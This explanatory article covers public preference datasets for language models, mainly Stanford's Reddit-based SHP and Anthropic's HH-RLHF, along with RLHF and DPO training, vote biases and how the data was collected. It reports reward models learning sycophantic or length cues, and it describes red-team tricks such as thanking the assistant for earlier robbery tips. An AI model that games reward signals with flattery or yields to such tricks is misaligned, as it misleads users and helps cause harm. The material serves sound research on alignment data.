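# Reddit votes and Anthropic's HH-RLHF as default preference data for open language models

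## What is a preference dataset, and how does it shape a model?

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking the preferred answer. Developers train language models on these pairs to influence the length, tone, and caution of the models' answers.

Gathering labels is expensive, so developers of open models (language models whose weights anyone can download and tune further) have often used public datasets instead of making their own. For HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with its language models and choose between two replies at each turn, as Bai, Jones and colleagues describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A group at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from 385,563 pairs of comments on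 the discussion site Reddit and inferred the labels from users' votes. For the later UltraFeedback, Cui, Yuan and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-4, rather than people, score four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts (*ULTRAFEEDBACK*, 2023). Researchers call such labels AI feedback.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model first learns to predict text. Pretraining adjusts its parameters until it gives high probability to the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. This objective doesn't reward usefulness. Given the question "How do I keep basil fresh?", a purely pretrained model may well continue with three more questions, because a forum page might continue that way.

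The standard remedy has three steps, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described for OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate them. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts the next token, but in examples of the behaviour its developers want. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six preference pairs, and ranking nine yields thirty-six. Third, the researchers used those pairs to train the model further. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

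Developers go beyond the first step, instead of just writing more good answers, mostly because answers are easier to compare than to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that for properties such as politeness or tone, there is rarely a single correct response that a person could write out. For example, someone who could not define the right tone for a condolence letter can still tell which of two drafts is worse.

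### One pair, two routes

In an invented example, a labeller compares two answers to the prompt "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" and picks Answer A. Answer A opens with "Great question!", gives three to four days in a sealed container, includes advice to cool the rice quickly, and ends with a link to a web page that does not exist. Answer B reads, in full, "Three to four days, if you cooled it quickly."

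A and B give the same advice, but A is longer and friendlier, and it has a link. The labeller may have liked any of these things, or may have been in a hurry, but the dataset records only that the labeller chose A.

**The reward model.** On the older route, developers first train a reward model: a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. To connect rewards with labels they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

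$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. If rice answers A and B have rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. With equal rewards the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%. We can also use the formula to infer the difference from people's choices. If three people in four choose A, the difference that fits is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

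Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the dataset. If A scores 1 higher than B, this loss is 0.31 when the label is A and 1.31 when it is B. Each training step changes the parameters to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and by more when the prediction was further off. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons predicted probabilities very close to the observed rates, but that the scores became unreliable once later training pushed them far above the usual range.

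Next the reward model takes over the labeller's job. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. The full objective is

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times (\text{distance from the starting model})$$

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. Without that penalty the model can drift into odd text that happens to score well. There is also a cheaper use that needs no further training, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes: sample N answers, score them all, and show the user only the best. A larger N applies more pressure towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

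**Direct preference optimization.** The newer route, DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above and used the fact that it has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

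$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

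Training makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start. The two models are identical at first, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that A wins is 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reaching 73% takes a difference of 10 between the logarithms. For example, A could become about 148 times as likely as before, and B 148 times less likely. For an answer of fifty tokens, that is a change of only about 10% per token.

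DPO made public datasets even more convenient. Strictly, the answers in the pairs should come from the model about to be trained, but Rafailov and colleagues noted that in practice people would like to reuse existing public data. For cases where the model that produced the answers is unavailable, they suggested fine-tuning on the chosen answers first and then running DPO, so one downloaded file is enough for both stages.

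The choice of dataset seems to matter more than the choice of training method. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from one open model and compared the two methods on five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their benchmarks. When they used only DPO and tried 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. That gap is wide, although the comparison is rough because the datasets differ in size and the bottom of the range is largely due to poor safety scores from one source of data.

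### Training recovers whatever predicts the label

Both loss functions take two texts and a label, and neither has a term for quality. Learning any feature of the texts that helps predict the label will lower the loss. If answers with links win more often than answers without them, a reward model that scores links highly fits the data better, even if no labeller cared about links. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call a feature that predicts the label an expressed preference. They point out that a model can learn such a feature even if it didn't cause anyone's choice.

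Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, like the dead link in the rice example, even though Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful.

An experiment with a planted cue suggests how strong this effect could be. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes an altered copy of Anthropic's training pairs, in which the same sycophantic phrase opens 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the phrase occurs independently in the two answers, it appears only in the chosen answer in 64% of pairs, only in the rejected answer in 4%, and in both or neither in the other 32%. A reward model that always preferred the answer with the phrase, and picked at random when both or neither had it, would agree with 80% of the labels. For comparison, UltraRM, a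 reward model built by Cui and colleagues, agreed with 71% of the labels on Anthropic's real helpfulness pairs. A reward model that ignored such a cue would therefore lose a good deal of accuracy.

This can happen without anyone planting cues. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published findings that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of a human label. The later stage of training then amplifies small biases. If a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, the language model, which is optimised for that score, keeps shifting towards longer answers until the penalty stops it.

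The labels carry the intended signal as well as accidents. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a separate set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the models chose correctly 86% of the time, against a mean human score of 75%. But in each of the few cases where the models were confidently wrong, they scored a polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance.

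### Three choices in every dataset

If a model picks up whatever predicts the label, then the standard it absorbs depends on everything that went into the pairs. Movva and colleagues write the making of a dataset as a product of three distributions:

$$\Pr(\text{prompt}) \times \Pr(\text{two answers} \mid \text{prompt}) \times \Pr(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt, answers})$$

Somebody has to settle each of the three factors, if only by taking what is at hand.

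The prompts in a preference dataset determine which requests its standard covers. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and over 96% of the dataset was in English. A model can apply what it has learned to other requests, but no one has checked those results against a label.

The candidate answers limit what a label can show. If two answers share a trait, a choice between them gives no information about it. Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preferences" for the traits that do vary, and they compare two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Participants in both projects were told to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, prompted for four answers with "diverse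 values", and they differ more in substance. Participants in the two projects were therefore judging different things without knowing it. Labels are also limited in what they show about quality. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

A preference dataset also depends on the people or model that labelled it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions. The usual mathematics obscures whose preferences a model reflects. Liu and colleagues explain that the basic Bradley-Terry model assumes all labellers share one underlying set of preferences. If 60 of 100 labellers choose A over B, the fitted difference in reward is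 0.4, whether everyone was slightly unsure or two groups firmly disagreed.

The three public datasets differ on all three choices:

| Dataset | Prompts | Candidate answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Messages that crowdworkers typed | Replies from Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers' choices |
| SHP | Questions and requests in 18 Reddit forums | Comments by Reddit users | Reddit users' votes |
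| UltraFeedback | Instructions from six public datasets | Replies from a pool of 17 models | GPT-4's scores |

### A standard that no body adopted

Calling HH-RLHF and SHP a de facto standard means that developers use them by default, when they have no particular reason to use something else. No body adopted them, and they have no committee, text, or procedure for objections, as a formal standard would. Anthropic's researchers did not intend to set a norm for other people's models. Bai and colleagues state that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean, and that for the most part they let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit.

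A few lines of example code can set a default of this kind. Thinking Machines' *RLHF worked example*, part of the documentation for the company's model-tuning service, supplies a script that runs the whole pipeline and trains its preference model on Anthropic's comparisons. Anyone who runs the script unchanged adopts Anthropic's prompts and candidate answers, along with the crowdworkers' choices, probably without thinking of this as a decision about values.

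Collecting new human preference data is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, says early batches are often partly unusable, and observes that many new teams use AI feedback or someone else's reward model instead. These substitutes can still involve the older data. Cui and colleagues, for example, trained the reward model UltraRM partly on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness pairs.

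"Default" here describes which data developers use. Models trained on the same preference data may not behave alike, because a model's behaviour also depends, as Ouyang and colleagues note, on the pretrained model and the training method.

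## How does a Reddit vote become a preference label?

Registered Reddit users can vote a comment up or down, and the site shows the running total as the comment's score. SHP's labels come from those scores. Nobody asked the voters to compare two answers, so each label is a guess about what a group of people would have chosen. Its accuracy depends a lot on which pairs of comments SHP's makers accepted as evidence.

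### Reddit before SHP

OpenAI had already built a preference dataset on Reddit posts, but without using the votes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from about three million posts whose writers had added a short summary. They kept 123,169, generated more summaries with language models, and paid labellers to choose the better of two summaries of the same post. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

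Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, used the votes as preference labels. They were working at Microsoft on a chatbot whose replies people would find engaging, and they argued that judging engagement takes something like a large collective vote, which a single annotator can't supply. From Reddit threads of 2011 and 2012, they took 40.7 million pairs of replies to the same comment and labelled the reply with more net upvotes as the better one. Early replies collect more votes, so to limit this bias they paired only replies posted within an hour of each other and required the winner to lead by a set margin.

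Anthropic's researchers tried forum votes a year later, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They made 1.1 million pairs from about fifty subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they believed had the best data. Each pair was two comment threads that differed only in the final comment, and they labeled as "better" the thread whose final comment had more upvotes. The paper describes no correction for when the comments were posted. The researchers also made 5.8 million pairs from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism.

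A preference model trained on these pairs first, then on a small dataset for the actual task, and so needed fewer task examples. The gain was clearest for models above about a billion parameters with only 500 task pairs to learn from. However, the forum rankings themselves seem to have been of limited use. The first stage worked better when the researchers converted each ranked pair into two simpler exercises, in which the model learned to attach the tag "good" to the winning text and "bad" to the losing one. This raised later accuracy by about five points with 500 task pairs and two points with 5,000. They suspected that a model that has learned a forum's ranking must partly unlearn it before it can learn another. Using the preference loss alone in the first stage was typically worse than skipping that stage. It helped only when combined with ordinary next-token training on the winning texts,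 perhaps because a model trained on the preference loss alone learns trivial features such as length.

Anthropic did not release its Reddit pairs. SHP is a public dataset based on the same idea, with a different method of choosing the pairs.

### Building the dataset

Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky made SHP, and Stanford describes their method on the dataset's card, its documentation page. They chose 18 subreddits, each with at least 100,000 subscribers. They wanted forums where posts usually ask a question or give an instruction, users value replies for being helpful, and answers have some objective basis. The last criterion rules out "AskAmericans", for example, but not "askscience".

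The makers applied these criteria to whole forums and did not check individual comments against them. A few of the chosen forums only loosely meet the objectivity requirement. In "changemyview", users try to argue a poster out of an opinion, and in "asksciencefiction" they answer questions about fictional worlds. Together these two forums supply 74,591 pairs, 19% of the dataset.

Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than a subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts, so SHP's creators started with those and used Reddit's search function to find the 25 posts most similar to each. This gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. The prompts in SHP are therefore popular questions and questions that resemble them.

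A score on Reddit is

$$\text{score} = 1 + \text{upvotes} - \text{downvotes}$$

so a comment with no votes has a score of 1. The makers then applied several filters:

- The post had to be a piece of text, as opposed to a link, with a score of at least 10. It had to date from before 2023, and its writer could not have edited it. They left out posts with an over-18 label.
- Each comment had to reply directly to the post and have a score of at least 2, which takes at least one upvote.
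- They dropped comments by moderators, by deleted users and by the person who wrote the post.
- They collected at most 50 comments per post.

The cap of 50 exists because a few posts attract a huge number of comments, and possible pairs grow roughly with the square of the comment count. Ten comments make 45 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. Even with the cap, one busy post could contribute hundreds of pairs that share a prompt and reuse the same comments.

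Because of the minimum score, both comments in every pair have more upvotes than downvotes, so SHP contains no answers that voters rejected outright. The label shows which of two liked answers people liked more. The margin can be a single vote, as when a comment with a score of 3 beats one with a score of 2.

After filtering, 385,563 pairs remained, spread unevenly across subreddits. The subreddit for engineers supplies 62,888 of them. "askculinary" and "askbaking" together supply 98,014, so about a quarter of SHP is about food. The medical forum, "askdocs", accounts for less than 2%. The training set contains about 90% of the posts in each subreddit, and the rest are divided between the validation and test sets. Because the split is by post, the same question can't appear in both training and test data.

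### The later comment has to win

Scores depend on timing as well as on what people like, since an early comment has longer to collect votes. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of online peer support for mental health, tested whether this head start alone explains the advantage of early comments on Reddit. It simulated voters who arrive at an even rate and choose at random among the comments already there. Early comments did well in the simulation because they were available to more voters, but they did even better in the real data.

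ELI5, an older public dataset of Reddit answers, provides comments and their scores but leaves users to account for how long each comment was visible. SHP includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, since longer exposure can't explain that comment's lead. If the earlier comment has the higher score, the reason could be quality or exposure, so SHP excludes the pair.

Stanford gives two contradictory versions of this rule. In the card's introduction, it says the preferred comment was written after the other one, but in the list of filters further down, it says the preferred comment was written "no later than" the other one, which would keep the pairs that the introduction rules out.

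The card's own example shows which version is right. The documentation of the dataset's larger successor, *SHP-2*, reprints it with all its numbers. Someone in "askculinary" asks for a faster way than tweezers to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds. One comment, with 340 points, suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down plant tissue. The other, with 166 points, is about raspberry stains on a dress and doesn't address the question. The label favours the enzyme comment, which was posted two seconds after the other, according to the timestamps. Every record in the data also has a "seconds_difference" field, which gives the number of seconds by which the preferred comment followed the less preferred one. The card says this value is never negative. Under the version in the list of filters it could never be positive, so that version must be a mistake. *Parameter Efficient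 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which used SHP, likewise describes the winning comment as the one that has more votes and has not been visible for longer.

The rule has a cost, which is easiest to see in an invented case. Suppose a post has three comments, which in order of posting score 500, 200 and 300. Three pairs are possible:

| Pair | Does the later comment have the higher score? | Result |
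|---|---|---|
| First (500) and second (200) | No | Dropped |
| First (500) and third (300) | No | Dropped |
| Second (200) and third (300) | Yes | Kept, with the third preferred |

The dataset does not include the answer that voters liked best. A reward model trained on this post learns only that the third comment was preferred to the second.

Leaving aside comments posted at the same time, the first comment on a post can enter SHP only as a rejected answer, and the last only as a chosen one. If each comment scores lower than the one before it, the post contributes no pairs. So even if the first comment is the best answer, it is either left out or, if a later comment scores higher, included as a rejected answer.

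In SHP, the chosen comment is almost always the later one. A reward model isn't given the timestamps, but some phrases are more common in late comments. For example, nobody can write "The other answers here are wrong" until there are other answers. If such phrases are frequent enough, the model may learn to favor comments that contain them.

Gao and colleagues instead used a one-hour window, which keeps early winners, so the best answer in the example above could appear. But it also lets a comment win with up to an hour's head start, which is a long time in a fast-moving thread. Stanford's rule seems safer for deciding who won a given pair, but it produces a lopsided sample of pairs.

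Neither method accounts for a comment's position on the page. Reddit sorts comments by votes by default, so a comment that gets a few lucky votes soon after it is posted moves up, and more people see it. This can happen to later comments as well as earlier ones.

### What the votes leave out

The label in SHP is supposed to reflect which of two answers is more helpful. Stanford warns in the dataset card that the preferred answer isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources. The card lists "askhistorians" as an exception because its moderators are strict and expect citations. But strict moderation doesn't make votes a measure of accuracy. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), a study of feedback on Reddit, notes that some moderators of similar communities don't consider upvotes a reliable sign of quality, though they don't dispute that upvotes show what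 a community likes.

The labels also don't cover harm. The dataset's makers chose well-moderated forums with policies against harassment and removed over-18 posts, and the score filter then removed comments that users had voted down. The remaining data contains few toxic answers, so a model can't learn to recognise them from it. Stanford points users to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF for that purpose.

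A harder problem is that voters can see the current score before they vote. In *Social influence bias*, published in *Science* in 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured how much this affects voters with a randomised experiment. They worked with a news site that resembled Reddit but which they could not name. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* gives the numbers. Between December 2010 and May 2011, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups. They immediately gave 4,049 comments one upvote and 1,942 one downvote, and left 95,290 alone. Users then cast 308,515 votes on the comments.

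Compared with the untouched group, an artificial upvote made the next person to view a comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. An artificial downvote drew some further downvotes, but other users upvoted the comment to correct it, and the two reactions cancelled out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the team found little sign that the fake votes had attracted a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

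How far this herding carries over to SHP is uncertain, because it depended on the topic. MIT News reports that it appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. SHP draws on forums such as those for baking and legal advice, which are not much like any of these topics.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes an experiment on Reddit itself that gave a rather different result. In late 2013 and early 2014, a program picked a new comment every two minutes and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. It recorded the comment's score four days later. Among 96,486 comments, those with an artificial upvote did not end with a significantly higher average score. Tests that compare whole distributions did detect a difference, but it faded when the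 vote came an hour late. A single artificial downvote cut the final score by 37.4% on average.

The two sites order comments differently, which may explain the conflict. The site in the earlier experiment sorted them by recency, so a downvote did not hide a comment and other users could offset it. Reddit sorts by votes and by default shows only the top 200 comments, and Glenski and Weninger think that one early downvote in a large thread may be enough to hide a comment. If they are right, the main distortion in SHP would come from decent answers hidden by early downvotes. Those answers would either miss the minimum score and be left out of the dataset, or stay in it wrongly labeled as the less preferred answer.

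Whichever experiment is the better guide, effects of this size mostly matter for labels when the two comments have close scores. Suppose that two comments would score 100 and 110 if voters couldn't see scores. A 25% lift raises the first to 125 and reverses the label. If the second comment would have scored 220, the same lift wouldn't change the label. But 25% is an average, and luck can move a single comment's score much further.

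There is also evidence that votes reflect a post's appeal. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, recorded the votes on posts in five subreddits every ten minutes for about two weeks. He estimated the score each post would have reached if the same number of people had seen every post, using a statistical model that separates a post's appeal from the effects of its page position and age, and in most cases from the effect of the score already displayed. He tested the method on data from an earlier music download experiment, in which one group of listeners had seen the songs in random order without popularity figures, and it recovered the songs' true appeal well.

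On Reddit, the rank correlation between estimated quality and actual score ranged from 0.54 in "worldnews" to 0.75 in "todayilearned", where 1 would be a perfect match. Mediocre posts rarely ended up among the most popular. This is reassuring, but Stoddard studied posts, not comments, and had to leave out the many posts that got hardly any votes. His "quality" is also the vote total a post would get under fair conditions, so it still measures what people like. The SHP card includes thanks to him for pointing out that the dataset's labels may differ from what independent voters would have chosen.

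*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view. SHP therefore reflects the preferences of a small minority of visitors to a site whose users are disproportionately male and Western.

### Predicting the votes: SteamSHP

The SHP team trained two models to predict votes from the text of the comments, which no model could do if votes were mostly luck. The larger one, *SteamSHP-XL*, has 3 billion parameters and starts from FLAN-T5, an open language model from Google. It was trained on SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. It reads a post and two responses and outputs the letter of the response it predicts people will find more helpful.

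On test pairs it is right 72.8% of the time, averaged over the 18 subreddits and Anthropic's data, where guessing would give 50%. A version with 780 million parameters, about a quarter of the size, reaches 72.0%. The results vary a good deal by forum:

| Subreddit | Pairs in SHP | Accuracy of SteamSHP-XL |
|---|---|---|
| askengineers | 62,888 | 71.8% |
| askculinary | 50,367 | 72.0% |
| askbaking | 47,647 | 67.4% |
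| changemyview | 41,646 | 70.4% |
| askacademia | 35,253 | 74.4% |
| asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 72.8% |
| legaladvice | 23,287 | 80.7% |
| explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 73.9% |
| askscience | 15,192 | 71.1% |
| askphilosophy | 11,592 | 69.1% |
| askhr | 9,331 | 77.4% |
| askphysics | 8,360 | 80.0% |
| askdocs | 7,219 | 72.1% |
| askanthropology | 4,381 | 75.9% |
| askvet | 3,694 | 77.4% |
| askhistorians | 3,541 | 74.8% |
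| askcarguys | 3,503 | 75.7% |
| asksocialscience | 3,041 | 73.1% |

Accuracy is not consistently higher on forums with more data. The model does worst on baking, the third-largest source, and almost best on physics, which has less than a fifth as many pairs. Figures for the smallest forums are unreliable, since "askcarguys" has only 117 test pairs, but the 13-point gap between legal advice and baking is too large to be chance. Perhaps voters on legal questions agree more about what a good answer looks like, or good legal answers share some surface feature that is easy to detect.

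A preference's predictability also depends on the margin of victory. SHP records a score ratio for each pair, the winner's score divided by the loser's. The raspberry pair's ratio is 340/166, or about 2.05. Stanford observes that strong preferences are easier to predict than weak ones, and recommends reporting accuracy as a curve over the score ratio instead of as a single number.

Training on pairs with a high score ratio also helps. In a test on "askculinary", SHP's makers trained one model on pairs with a ratio of at least 2, using no more than five pairs from any post. It beat a model trained on more data with weaker preferences, at least on test pairs with a ratio below 3.5, and they saw no real downside. They filtered the data for SteamSHP-XL in the same way and also limited its length, which left 125,000 of the 392,000 available training examples.

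The ratio is a crude measure of confidence, however. Scores of 4 and 2 have the same ratio as scores of 340 and 170, though the first pair differs by two votes and the second by 170. SHP includes the raw scores, so users can calculate a better measure. *VPO* (2024) describes a training method that converts the two vote totals into a target probability, so narrow and wide wins get different labels.

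Standards for a good answer also differ between forums. Stanford warns that a model trained on cooking votes will do poorly on votes about cars. *ComPO* (2024) trained reward models on Reddit preferences with and without the subreddit's name in the input, and those given the name predicted votes more accurately. When developers pool all 18 forums and remove the names, a reward model learns some average of the forums' standards, weighted heavily towards engineering and food.

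SteamSHP can also score a single answer if the user enters it as the first response, leaves the second blank, and takes the model's probability for the first as the score. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on four of SHP's subreddits and uses the smaller SteamSHP to measure their alignment. A high score there means SteamSHP predicts that Reddit users would have voted for the answer.

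Even a predictable label can be poor training data. *Human or Synthetic?* (November 2026) compared several sources of human preference data at different budgets. Models trained on HelpSteer3, another human-labelled dataset, improved steadily as the budget grew. Those trained on SHP levelled off or got worse, and in every model family they fell below the same model without that training. Neither restricting SHP to certain domains nor filtering it by score closed the gap. The researchers suspect the preference signal itself, partly because the labels come from Reddit scores rather than from annotators with instructions.

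A mismatch in format may partly explain SHP's poor result, since the test resembled Anthropic's helpfulness data and SHP's answers are forum comments of very uneven length. The models trained on SHP also had the most variable answer lengths in the study. But HH-RLHF also came out behind HelpSteer3 even though it resembled the test, so similarity to the test can't be the whole explanation. Filtering by score ratio makes votes easier to predict, but in this study it did not make them good training data.

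### SHP-2 and the question of permission

The successor, SHP-2, has 4.8 million pairs, more than twelve times as many as the original. Its pairs come from 59 Stack Exchange sites and 70 subreddits, including new ones such as "espresso", "crochet" and "puppy101". The timestamp rule is the same.

Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* filters Stack Exchange data more loosely than Reddit data because Stack Exchange is more strictly moderated. A post needs a score of only 5, can have any number of answers, and can have been edited as long as the edit came before the answers. *SHP-2* also allows answers with negative scores, reasoning that a low score on Stack Exchange usually indicates a mistake rather than abuse and is therefore a useful signal. As a result, the Stack Exchange data includes answers that voters judged to be bad, which the Reddit data lacks.

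SHP's licence section, last updated in March 2023, doesn't name a standard licence. Stanford states that the makers scraped Reddit under its API terms of use, without contacting the company or having a written agreement with it. Under those terms, users own what they write, and Reddit grants only a revocable licence to "copy and display" the content, which the recipient can't pass on. The makers say such scraping is common in research and cite examples including ELI5 and Anthropic's unpublished pairs. They accept no responsibility for what others do with the data and reserve the right to change the dataset and its licence.

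Reddit's terms had become more explicit by July 2023, when SHP-2's makers updated its licence section. They now say their scraping followed a "historical version" of the terms. They quote the current version, which grants no right to train a machine learning model on users' content unless the rightsholders expressly permit it. They add that training without this permission may still be legal, depending on the country, and give Japan as an example. Permission to reuse the Stack Exchange data is clearer, since its Creative Commons licence lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms.

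## How was HH-RLHF collected, and what is in it?

SHP's comparisons are inferred from Reddit votes, whereas Anthropic paid people to compare answers directly for HH-RLHF. This makes the labels in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF easier to interpret. In the harmlessness part, however, the answer labeled as preferred in each pair is the one the worker did not pick.

### Two tasks with opposite instructions

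In both tasks, a crowdworker typed a message in a chat window and picked one of two replies. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the dataset, the two entries in each pair share the whole preceding conversation as their prompt and differ only in the final reply.

In the helpfulness task, workers could ask for anything that involves text, such as an answer to a question, an edit or a discussion of a plan, and they chose the more helpful and honest reply. Anthropic also gave workers longer guidance, which Bai and colleagues reproduce. Under this guidance, a good assistant helps as a friend or an expert would, stays polite, and turns down highly inappropriate requests. One example is a question about the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic told workers never to reward a reply with an exact fare, since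 the model can't look up prices. A reply that admits this is good, and one that also gives a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars is better.

The helpfulness labels therefore also reflect some of Anthropic's views on honesty and refusals, at least where workers followed the guidance. Anthropic had asked workers to fact-check plausible claims and to view any web link "with great suspicion", but they often chose responses with dead links. The researchers had not expected workers to check much.

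The other task, titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", was red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Workers tried to get the model to use toxic language or to help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery. Anthropic suggested tricks, such as thanking the assistant for yesterday's robbery tips and asking for more. At each turn, workers chose the *more harmful* reply. Anthropic warned them about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

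Before these choices can be used to train a harmless model, the labels have to be reversed so that the reply the worker passed over becomes the preferred one. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, summarises the procedure as a worker labelling the response "deemed more helpful or harmless", which matches the final label but not the red-teamers' original choice.

Anthropic reversed the question for two reasons. It wanted workers to be able to fully trick the models, because other projects at the company studied harmful behaviour. Also, in early versions of the task, some workers got confused and often made errors when they had to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful reply.

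The question workers were asked affected the prompts as well as the labels, because each conversation continues from the reply the worker picked. Helpfulness conversations tend to improve as they go on, and red-team conversations tend to get worse. By the third turn of a red-team conversation, the prompt contains two replies that a worker selected for being harmful.

Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference, so the dataset has no ties. Anthropic treated all the others as equal, whether the preference was moderate or overwhelming.

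### The workers and the models

Anthropic recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and hired others through the freelance site Upwork. Early on, the researchers found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. They read samples of these workers' conversations and built a group of about 30 "select" workers, half of them from Upwork, who regularly received the most important tasks. A second, looser group from Mechanical Turk mostly did red teaming.

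The researchers chose workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied, because they thought people who hold interesting conversations would also judge replies well. They didn't select for label quality, and when they later compared the workers' choices with their own, agreement was poor.

Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters, at three stages of development:

| Part | Source of the replies | Helpfulness pairs | Red-team pairs |
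|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A first model with little assistant training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection-sampled | The first model's best reply, usually out of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained on the feedback so far, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The first model was "context-distilled", so it behaved roughly like a plain language model whose prompt includes sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. For the second part, a reward model trained on the base data picked the best of several replies. The third part used models trained with reinforcement learning. At this stage, Upwork workers could also rewrite a reply, and Anthropic recorded the rewrite as preferred to the original. These pairs make up less than 10% of the online data.

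The later parts contain better replies, which are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampled data and 67% on the online data. The later parts also seem to be more useful for training. Bai and colleagues trained one model on the base helpfulness data and another on an equal mix of all three parts, with the same total number of pairs, and workers clearly preferred the second.

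The harmlessness data comes almost entirely from the first and weakest model, which accounts for about 95% of the red-team pairs but 37% of the helpfulness pairs. The other helpfulness pairs come from two later generations of models.

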